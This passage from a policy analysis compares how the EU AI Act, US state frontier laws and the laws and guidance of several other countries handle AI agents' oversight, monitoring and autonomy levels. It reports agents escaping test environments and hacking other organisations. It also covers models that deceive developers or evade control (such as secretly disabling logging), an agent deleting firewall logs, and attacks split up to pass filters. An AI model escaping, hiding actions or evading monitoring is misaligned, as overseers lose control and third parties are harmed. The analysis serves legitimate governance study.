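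The criticism about misuse is that providers of models with systemic risk have detailed duties to guard against it, while providers of agents have only general security duties. Gardhouse and Oueslati add that the attacks listed in Article 15 include poisoned training data and deceptive inputs but not prompt injection. Their point about prompt injection seems weak. The list is not exhaustive, and Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use or outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities, which describes prompt injection well.

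The paper's argument about the safeguards themselves is stronger. A filter may block a request for weapon instructions but miss an attack split into dozens of harmless-looking tasks, and external evaluations at set intervals can miss it too. The Act allows providers to respond by monitoring whole sequences of actions, but does not require this of the provider of an ordinary coding agent.

The Act's data governance rules, in Article 10, mainly concern the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system. However, an agent keeps collecting data as it works and may carry details from a medical email into a shopping task. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the AI Act leaves fully in force, applies to personal data throughout a run. EU law therefore addresses this privacy problem but does not fully solve it, because a broad goal makes it difficult to say which data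 an agent needs, as the British regulator found under very similar rules.

Gardhouse and Oueslati see two equity problems. Well-resourced users gain more from agents, and the Act addresses this largely through non-binding provisions. Agents can also make unfair decisions, and the Act's main instrument against that is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Many private employers do not have to carry one out, and Gardhouse and Oueslati say the assessment is periodic, while agents need continuous monitoring.

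Unequal access is a fair concern, but a product safety law is an odd place to address it. The criticism understates what the Act does about unfair decisions. A private employer must still monitor its recruitment agent, the provider must look for bias in its data, and discrimination can be a reportable incident. The Digital Omnibus also lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, so an employer could check its agent's rejections for bias every month. The new rule doesn't require such checks, however, so the criticism still applies to employers that choose not to make them.

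The objection about oversight is the most persuasive. Article 14 requires a stop procedure that brings the system to a halt in a "safe state", but an agent may not have one mid-task. Stopping the household agent after it has cancelled the old broadband contract but before it has accepted the new one would leave the household offline. An agent may also complete a hundred transactions before anyone can stop it. The authors think Article 14 relies too heavily on human attention and too little on infrastructure such as automatic anomaly detection.

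Software could supply some of what is missing. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a system that pauses selected actions, asks a person to approve or reject them and logs the answer provides exactly the oversight envisioned in Article 14. They add that this works only if the software that selects the actions is well calibrated. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, would likewise move oversight to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents. Article 14 is flexible enough to allow either design. But a provider could also install a stop button, train the deployer's staff and claim that it had complied. Without a finished standard, an authority would have to contest such claims case by case.

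### What the Commission can already enforce

The Act's rules for models are further along. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out how providers must give access to a model and how proceedings open and close, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

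The AI Office and national authorities divide responsibility for finished products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office supervises compliance with the rules on transparency and banned practices for systems whose provider also made the model, and for those built into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most others. Two agents that run on the same model and do the same job can therefore fall under different regulators. Gardhouse and colleagues fear that this will slow intervention and doubt that regulators have enough expertise. Before the new powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

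The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke out of testing environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

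On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Headlines saying that the EU was already "investigating" the companies in October referred to the requests for information, not a formal investigation.

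### Does the Act cover tests inside a laboratory?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before release. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission cannot act on incidents that happened during tests. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Act contains support for both views. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. That duty would mean little if everything during development were exempt. But the article applies to providers of models, and a company could argue that it is not yet the provider of a model it has never released.

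Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape in which an agent breaks into another company's servers is very unlikely to meet that definition, even though it happens outside a laboratory or simulation.

The Commission's argument looks stronger if the company tested a model already on the market, because the exemption covers only work before release. Release can also come earlier than researchers expect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish code or models with their papers on sites such as GitHub may become liable under the Act.

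Under the lawyers' reading, a company could run a powerful agent based on an unreleased model on its own premises for months before the Act applied. Other EU law would still apply, since Article 2(8) requires research and testing to comply with it.

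## Where do the United States, South Korea, Japan and other countries place the duty?

California, New York and Illinois place the duty on the largest companies that train AI models. These developers must address the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The laws cover a case that the EU AI Act may miss, in which a developer runs a powerful agent on an unreleased model for its own use. In the United States, an agent used in a shop or household falls mainly under general law on fair dealing, contracts and automated decisions. South Korea has a binding AI act that classifies systems by field of use, while Japan's AI statute carries no penalties.

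### Three state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in a version the governor negotiated with lawmakers and signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed a third law on 6 July. It is the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

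The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The laws place their heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. A developer must publish a safety framework, post a report before it releases a new model, send its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois copied this design but allow 72 hours for an incident report, while California allows 15 days.

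New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating frontier models in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, although the requirement resembles a licence. Illinois requires these statements from January 2027 and delays the framework and audit duties until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

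### What do these laws require of an agent in use?

They require very little of a particular agent. In all three, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so an employer that puts an agent to work is not deploying it and has no duties. A software firm that builds an agent on another company's model also has no duties, unless it has trained a frontier model of its own.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes agents' conduct in its definition of catastrophic risk. One source of such risk is a model that acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Another is a model that evades the control of its developer or user. But the risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously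 injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so the definition would not cover an agent that emptied one family's bank account.

The Illinois act also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer might therefore try to blame an agent's harness or a faulty tool. That defence would probably fail if the model itself chose the harmful step.

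Incident reporting rules come closer to regulating runtime behavior. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm that has already happened. The fourth, which doesn't require harm to have occurred, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that secretly disabled its developer's logging during real work might qualify, but one that hid a payment from the household it worked for would not, because only deception of the developer counts. Loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is hurt, so an agent could break into another company's servers without necessarily triggering a report.

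None of the three laws expressly requires a developer to monitor agents that customers are using. The 72 hours in Illinois start when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened, and a developer that doesn't monitor its agents may never learn of one. However, the safety framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the developer must follow it, so a company whose framework promises to monitor running agents can be fined if it stops.

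New York and Illinois match California's maximum of $1 million for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later ones. These penalties give a company some reason to promise less. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the text introduced in January 2026, leaves slightly less room for vagueness than Illinois does, because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. Illinois requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

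The Illinois audit has the same limit. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. If the framework includes a monitoring commitment, the auditor should examine it, but nobody has to test an agent. Incident reporting is in a different section of the act, so the audit does not directly cover whether the developer reported incidents on time.

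The laws have the most force over agents that developers run themselves. The developer is then also the system provider and the deployer, so a rule aimed at the model's maker reaches the organisation that controls the agent. California's *SB 53*, for example, requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and New York and Illinois impose similar duties.

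DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the bodies that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. Neither requires an audit today, so Illinois is the only state that does.

### Fair dealing, contracts and automated decisions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that long predates AI agents. A company deceives its customers if it advertises that its agent always asks before paying and the agent doesn't. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

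Two older cases suggest how this could apply to agents. In 2016 a federal court found that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing parents for their children's in-app purchases without the parents' consent. An agent that spends its owner's money without real authority raises a similar problem, although the parents, unlike the agent's owner, had not delegated any shopping. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of, among other things, failing to regularly test or monitor its facial recognition after deploying it. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on whether poor monitoring was unfair.

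The FTC can therefore punish bad monitoring, but usually after the harm has occurred and one company at a time. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of this ban, and must instead obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

Contract law is more definite, and less favorable to the woman with the household agent. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. She could not escape the broadband contract just because she never saw it. She could still argue that the agent exceeded the authority she gave it, a question the model law leaves mostly to other law. The model law does let a person undo a mistake she makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to correct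 it. This rule covers a customer who types the wrong quantity into a seller's bot, but it does not extend to bad choices made by a person's own agent.

California has the most detailed rules on automated decisions. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare must notify people and generally let them opt out. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

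A manager who clicks "approve" on an agent's ranking without reading it would not satisfy that test. But a business can often avoid having to offer the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. California, like Britain, therefore mostly accepts review after the decision. Separate civil rights rules require California employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for at least four years. None of these rules covers the household agent's shopping.

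### Federal standards work

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and cannot issue fines. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme on agents in early 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the programme's aims as agents that people adopt with confidence, that work securely on their users' behalf and that connect smoothly with one another.

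The first steps were consultations. NIST took comments on securing agents until 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity until 2 April, and planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption, including in finance. The law firm Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part because the resulting standards may influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. This is the most likely way for the standards to bind anyone. For example, a federal agency could refuse to buy an agent without a verifiable identity long before Congress required one.

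### South Korea: human oversight in listed fields

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines an AI system as one that works "with various levels of autonomy and adaptability" (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025). Agents easily fit this definition, but greater autonomy does not by itself bring more duties.

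Human oversight is compulsory for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed field. The fields include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, public services, school assessment, biometrics in criminal investigations, and judgements about people, such as in hiring and lending. A recruitment agent would probably qualify, but the household agent would not, even if it could spend money freely.

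Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says an operator must check before deployment whether a system is high-impact. If it is, the operator must explain the system's results and main criteria, carry out a plan to protect users, and have people manage and supervise the system. This oversight duty is looser than a requirement for an approval checkpoint. An operator could comply by having a supervisor watch an agent's work and step in when needed.

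According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025), Korea's definition refers to the field in which a system is used, while the EU's refers largely to what the system is intended for. A Korean provider therefore cannot rely as easily on a disclaimer. It also has to judge before deployment how people will use the product, which the provider of an open-ended agent, such as a general assistant, may not know.

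South Korea's AI Framework Act places the operator's duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. A company that buys a recruitment agent for its own use may count only as a user, which would leave the supplier to arrange oversight of hiring it cannot see. According to *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law review article, the science ministry adjusted "who protects whom" through its later rules.

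A separate part of the act requires developers of the most heavily trained models to assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. This binding monitoring duty falls on the model's developer, not on each business that runs an agent.

Enforcement in South Korea has been light so far. The US government's International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is mostly deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. A company with poor oversight would normally face a corrective order first and a fine if it ignored the order.

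South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has issued five guidelines, covering the identification of high-impact AI, operators' duties, impact assessments, transparency and the safety of advanced AI. None is specifically about agents. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* ranks such guidelines lowest, below the act, its decree and the ministry's notices.

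The privacy regulator has given agents more attention. At an internal meeting in March, it raised the concern that an agent's authority could grow unintentionally as the agent links services, according to MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026). This is a weakness of granting permissions one at a time, because access to a calendar and access to a payment app may each seem modest, but an agent with both can book and pay. Digital Today reported that the regulator planned standards for how agents process personal data, with a target of June. Korean data protection law already lets people refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, or ask for an explanation, with some exceptions.

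### Japan: a statute without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, mainly places duties on the government. It created a headquarters under the prime minister to set AI policy and a national plan for AI. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and the government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance or advice. The act is binding law, but it has no fines, risk classes or requirement for human approval, and it imposes no duties about what an agent may do.

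Japan's economy and communications ministries give practical advice in their AI Guidelines for Business. The guidelines are voluntary and divide responsibilities among AI developers, AI providers and business users, who correspond closely to model providers, system providers and deployers. In March 2026 the ministries extended the guidelines to agents and to AI that controls physical machines, and advised businesses to keep human judgement in the process. As in Singapore, the company decides where that judgement is needed.

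The Japanese economy ministry's guidelines on electronic commerce also cover simple automated purchases, such as orders placed through smart speakers. In the ministry's view, if a speaker mistakes ordinary conversation for an order, no contract arises because the customer never meant to buy anything. This would not help much with the broadband contract, because the household agent recognized its instruction correctly and then made a choice that its owner may not have wanted.

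### Joint advice from the Five Eyes agencies

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on AI agents. CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance with its five partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency.

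*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from a group of agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate, takes a stricter starting position than Singapore's framework. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether ordinary automation, or dropping a low-value process, would carry less risk.

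The agencies advise that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when the agent must ask for approval. An agent that decides for itself can misjudge the cases that matter, or an attacker can persuade it that nothing unusual is happening. The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action in advance, such as a system reset, network egress (sending data out of the network) or the deletion of critical records. They also want requests to delete logs held until a person has reviewed them.

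One of the agencies' scenarios shows why logs get special treatment. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. An insider asks it to apply an update on every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, destroying evidence that an investigator might need. The permissions are at least as much at fault as the agent, so the agencies recommend keeping agents where they cannot write to logs.

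The agencies also propose checking individual actions while the agent runs. In another of their scenarios, a customer-support system checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over one of its components and uses the old permissions to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check. To prevent this, the agencies propose a central service that verifies identity and authority for each request. The service resembles the runtime checkpoints that Singapore's financial regulator has proposed with industry, and it doesn't depend on a person paying attention.

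For monitoring, they recommend recording prompts, tool calls, memory use, reasoning, decisions and actions, and comparing what an agent reports with independent system logs. They also recommend alerts or automatic pauses when behaviour departs from a baseline, and regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the approved goal. They concede that the logs can be huge, repetitive and hard to learn from, and that agents can work faster than people can watch. They do not specify how long to keep the logs.

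Some of the advice needs interpretation before anyone could apply it. An agent that searches the web constantly sends out data, so requiring approval for all network egress would stop it at nearly every step. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and adding a person for high-stakes ones. Agents running on the same model may well make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

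Limiting agents to low-risk tasks is also somewhat at odds with setting approval rules for high-impact actions. The agencies seem to reason that an agent with a low-risk task can still end up taking a high-risk action, and they ask designers to prevent this.

The guidance creates no legal duty in any of the five countries and describes itself as general material, not legal advice. Like Singapore's framework, it may still serve as evidence in a negligence claim. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions, advice that the woman who gave her agent her inbox and a payment card did not follow.

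### Hong Kong, Vietnam and India

On 25 August 2026, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published guidance on AI agents, including the checklist based partly on TC260's guidelines. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and Data Privacy* quotes the guidance's definition of agents, which refers to autonomous perception, memory and decision-making in almost the same words as China's Opinions. Linklaters reads the guidance as indicating what the commissioner considers compliant.

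The guidance supplements a 2024 framework in which the commissioner recommended continuous monitoring, and more human oversight for higher-risk AI. In the checklist, the commissioner also tells organisations to explain in their privacy policies how agents process personal data, and to avoid agents with significant and unreasonable security risks. Only Hong Kong's data protection ordinance is binding. Under it, the commissioner can order a company to correct a breach, and ignoring the order is an offence. Türkiye's data protection authority had issued its own guideline on agents in March, as Çetin Kumkumoğlu (2026) reports in *Personal Data Protection Authority Has Published The Agentic AI Guideline*.

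Vietnam has gone further in binding law, though not specifically for agents. Its AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, with a transition period for existing systems. The law defines AI systems partly by their differing levels of autonomy, much as the Korean act does, and assigns duties by risk. Providers of high-risk systems must keep operating logs and design the systems so that people can supervise them and intervene. Deployers must monitor the systems in use. These duties resemble the EU's and, like them, do not require approval for each action.

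India has no AI statute, and its government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary. The most relevant official text on autonomy comes from a central bank committee, which recommended in August 2025 that financial firms have strong governance in place before they deploy AI that can act independently, including human oversight for medium- and high-risk uses. The recommendation is not binding until the regulator adopts it.

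### The instruments side by side

| Country and instrument | Legal force | Point of attachment | Approval duty | Monitoring duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: state frontier laws | Binding in California; New York from 2027; Illinois in stages from 2027 | Model release and the developer's internal use | None | Incident reports; any monitoring promised in the developer's framework |
| United States: FTC's ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Binding | Business conduct | None stated | None stated, but the FTC has treated poor monitoring as unfair |
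| United States: California's automated-decision rules | Binding, with main duties from 2027 | Deployment, for significant decisions about people | None; a human appeal can often replace the opt-out | No general duty; employers keep decision data under separate rules |
| United States: NIST's agent programme | Voluntary standards work | Product, including agent identity | None | None |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Binding, with most fines deferred | Product, by field of use; also the largest models | Human oversight of high-impact AI, without approval of each action | Incident monitoring for the largest models |
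| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Binding, without penalties | Mainly government policy | None | None |
| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business | Guidance | Model, product and deployment | Human judgement recommended | Recommended |
| Five Eyes: joint guidance | Guidance | Product, deployment and individual actions | Recommended before high-impact actions | Continuous monitoring and logs recommended |
| Hong Kong: privacy commissioner's guidance | Guidance, alongside binding privacy law | Deployment | Human oversight recommended according to risk | Recommended |
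| Vietnam: AI law | Binding, with a transition period | Product and deployment, by risk | People must be able to intervene in high-risk systems | Logs and monitoring for high-risk systems |
| India: central bank committee's report | Recommendation | Deployment by financial firms | Human oversight recommended for medium and high risk | Recommended as part of governance |

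## Can rules be tied to an agent's degree of autonomy?

In South Korea and Vietnam, autonomy helps define an AI system but does not determine which duties apply to it. Lawmakers could tie duties to autonomy by sorting agents into tiers based on how much they decide alone. Grading machines this way is an old idea. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces it to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment.

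### System, setting or decision

A tier can apply to a whole system, the setting in which people use it, or a single decision. Kazakhstan classifies whole systems by autonomy. The American state laws classify whole models by training compute and the developer's revenue. The EU classifies mainly by setting, based on the provider's intended purpose. South Korea also classifies by setting, based on the field of use, and Vietnam assigns duties to systems by risk. China's three decision classes and the Five Eyes advice on approving high-impact actions apply to single decisions. Singapore's risk factors cover both settings and actions. Japan leaves classification to companies, and British regulators apply existing law without tiers.

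The choice of what to grade makes a large difference to the household agent. If the whole system is graded, the agent would stay in one tier all day. If the setting is graded, the agent's settings are shopping and bills, which EU lawmakers left out of the high-risk class. If each decision is graded, the agent could read a bill in one tier and sign a broadband contract in another a minute later.

### Two scales for agents

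The British regulators describe five levels of agent in their DRCF foresight paper. A "tool" does only what the user asks at that moment, such as summarising a document. An "assistant" plans a few steps, uses approved tools such as a calendar and proposes what to do next, but leaves the user to do it. An "operator" completes a bounded workflow, such as submitting an expense claim, once somebody authorises it, and handles routine exceptions. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work without constant prompting but needs approval for high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps with a budget limit and a kill switch. In March 2026 the regulators placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and considered the top two largely theoretical.

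The regulators cite a research scale that grades the user's role instead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. It illustrates each level with the same agent, given the same tools and asked for the same report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | How the user can step in |
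|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code while the user does the research | Directs everything; the agent acts only when invoked or approved |
| 2, collaborator | Drafts a plan, then works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3, consultant | Leads the research and asks which literature to explore further | Comments, pauses and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
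| 4, approver | Chooses sources and datasets, and asks only for logins or confirmation of the report's format | Resolves blockers and approves consequential actions |
| 5, observer | Produces the whole report alone | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

The two scales share labels that mean different things. The regulators use "operator" for a fairly independent agent, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user of the least independent one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale with an older one, which uses "consultant" for an AI at its second level. Feng and colleagues use that word for the user at their third level. A law that used one of these labels would have to define it.

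The scales also disagree about products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed Perplexity's Comet browser at levels 4 to 5 on the user-role scale, while the regulators still regarded their own top levels as largely theoretical. Both can be right because the regulators' levels rise with ability and independence together, while the user-role scale is meant to measure independence alone. Comet carries out a task without pausing for its user, but it does not manage resources or improve itself.

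Independence is harder to measure on its own than to define. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent operates. Testers would run the agent without help, then increase user involvement until it passed a set success rate. An agent that succeeded alone would be level 5. But an agent that never asks for help and usually fails would not reach level 5, although its user may need protection more.

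### Ability, permission and access

A single scale tends to merge what an agent can do with what its company allows it to do. A later paper, *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), describes a scheme from ExxonMobil that grades the two separately. The permitted level cannot exceed the capability level. Reviewers then consider the possible harm, whether staff can reverse it and who is accountable, and lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at the lowest level, the company should redesign the application.

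The permitted levels run from "hands on", where a person calls the agent for each small task, to "mind off", where people only set policies. At the third level, "eyes on", each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other protection. At the fourth, people set the goal and limits but do not approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. The household agent would be at the fourth level, which Zheng and colleagues expect companies to assign sparingly.

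Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep the user-role scale and add a second one for what the agent can reach. At the lowest level, the agent works only from text a person supplies. Higher levels add, in order, safe local tools, read access to outside sources, the ability to make changes that are easy to undo (such as drafts), and the ability to make changes that are hard to undo (such as payments). The two scales are close to IMDA's distinction between autonomy and action-space.

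Two examples from Safin and Balta show why one number is not enough. An agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings is highly autonomous, but it can only read outside sources, not change them. An agent that updates official records may have very little autonomy because an official triggers every step. Safin and Balta consider both workable in regulated settings and see the greatest barriers for an agent that has extensive access and also acts alone.

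### How driving automation does it

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 0 a person does all the driving. At level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car also drives itself only in certain conditions, but it can bring itself to safety if nobody takes over. A level 5 car is not limited to certain conditions. The levels measure how a person and a car divide the work, so a level 4 car may drive worse than a level 2 car with a good driver.

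Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets one threshold, the self-driving test. A vehicle passes if one of its features is meant to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, so a level 2 car does not qualify. This is simpler than the account in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, which presents British law on automated vehicles as built on levels of autonomy.

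Suppose a woman engages an authorised feature on a motorway and the car speeds. Under section 47 of the Act, she commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven, as long as she is in a position to take control but is not controlling it. She can lose this protection if she fails to take over in time after the car prompts her to. She remains responsible for other things, such as insurance.

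Responsibility for the driving passes to an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer. If a vehicle can travel with nobody in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee it, as the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. A regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation, but the company does not become guilty of speeding in the driver's place. Interface therefore overstates the Act when it describes the company as directly liable for the driving offence.

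This shift depends on a defined operating domain, because without one nobody could say in advance what the company had promised to handle. Each authorisation must specify how a person engages and disengages the feature, and the locations and circumstances in which it passes the test, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A regulator can therefore test the feature on motorways, for example, against the standard of a careful and competent human driver. After a crash, investigators can establish whether the feature was on and whether the car was somewhere it was allowed to drive itself.

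Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the liability rules did not take effect then. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well the shift in liability works.

### Do the levels transfer to agents?

Interface proposes five levels of agent autonomy, with liability mostly on the user at levels 1 to 3 and shifting towards developers at levels 4 and 5. The principle is sensible, since a person who cannot control an agent can do little to prevent harm. Interface hopes that stricter liability at the higher levels would encourage developers to build in approvals and other controls. It might equally encourage them to add a token approval button that shifts liability back to the user.

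Interface acknowledges two gaps in the comparison. Cars operate in a somewhat bounded domain, and the Act requires an authority to certify self-driving cars before use, while no authority does this for agents. Users therefore need to choose an agent more carefully. Otherwise they might pick the most autonomous one available because they expect someone else to pay for its mistakes.

A bigger obstacle is that an agent's autonomy level can change without a new release. Staufer and colleagues, who documented 30 agents from public information, found that ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but a business can change this, and agents that start automatically can run at level 5. The certificates Feng and colleagues propose would need renewal whenever an agent's tools or environment changed. That may be manageable for a company's recruitment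 agent, but not for a household agent that is connected to a new account every few weeks. A regulator could instead certify the highest level the settings allow, but that would put most flexible products together in the top tiers.

Autonomy is also a poor guide to danger when agents differ in what they can access. Feng and colleagues accept that a level 5 agent may be justified in a sandbox, where its mistakes cannot affect the outside world. An agent that asks for approval before every bank transfer is at a lower level, but its user could lose her savings by carelessly approving one.

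Long tasks are also a problem because they mix decisions of every tier. The household agent might read bills without asking, consult its owner on whether price or speed matters more, and wait for her approval before paying. If its tier depended on the decision it makes most independently, the agent would be in the top tier just for reading bills. Averaging the tiers would hide the one decision that needed control. An automated car also makes many kinds of decision, but they are all part of driving, and its authorisation covers them together.

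### Kazakhstan's autonomy classes

Article 17(2) of Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 18 January 2026, divides AI systems into three classes of autonomy, according to the unofficial English translation. A low-autonomy system produces recommendations or options, and a person always makes the final choice and acts on it. A medium-autonomy system makes decisions itself, but a person can correct or cancel them. With a high-autonomy system, correcting or cancelling its decisions is "completely excluded or technically impossible".

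A system's autonomy class has very little legal effect. Under Article 17(2), its only consequence is that other laws will set the specifics of creating and operating highly autonomous systems. The article sets no separate duties for low- and medium-autonomy systems. Owners must manage risks and keep every system secure, whatever its autonomy, and the documentation they need depends on the system's impact on people's safety and rights. A separate scale classifies systems as minimal, medium or high risk according to what would happen if they failed or stopped.

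Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, also tie the stricter duties to high risk and only describe the autonomy classes. They say the law requires audits of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. The AI law expressly requires an audit only from owners who apply to have a system listed as trusted, so the wider duty presumably comes from information security rules. They also report a new ban on automated processing that alters a person's legal rights without that person's explicit consent. This ban may matter more than the autonomy class for an agent that signs contracts.

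The classes would be hard to apply even if they carried duties. Most commercial agents would probably fall in the medium class, since they act alone but somebody can usually correct at least some of what they do. The household agent's owner can undo some of its acts but not others, so it seems to fit both the medium and the high class.

Lawyers already disagree about the lowest class. Chambers' *Digital Compliance 2026* reports that online shops may consider their recommendation feeds low-autonomy because the customer decides what to buy. The article argues that the "person" in the definition must be someone working for the system's owner, and no employee checks each recommendation before it appears. The definition doesn't specify who that person is. The law's bans on manipulation and similar practices apply to every system, although some businesses may hope that a low class would exempt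 them.

### Grading each action instead

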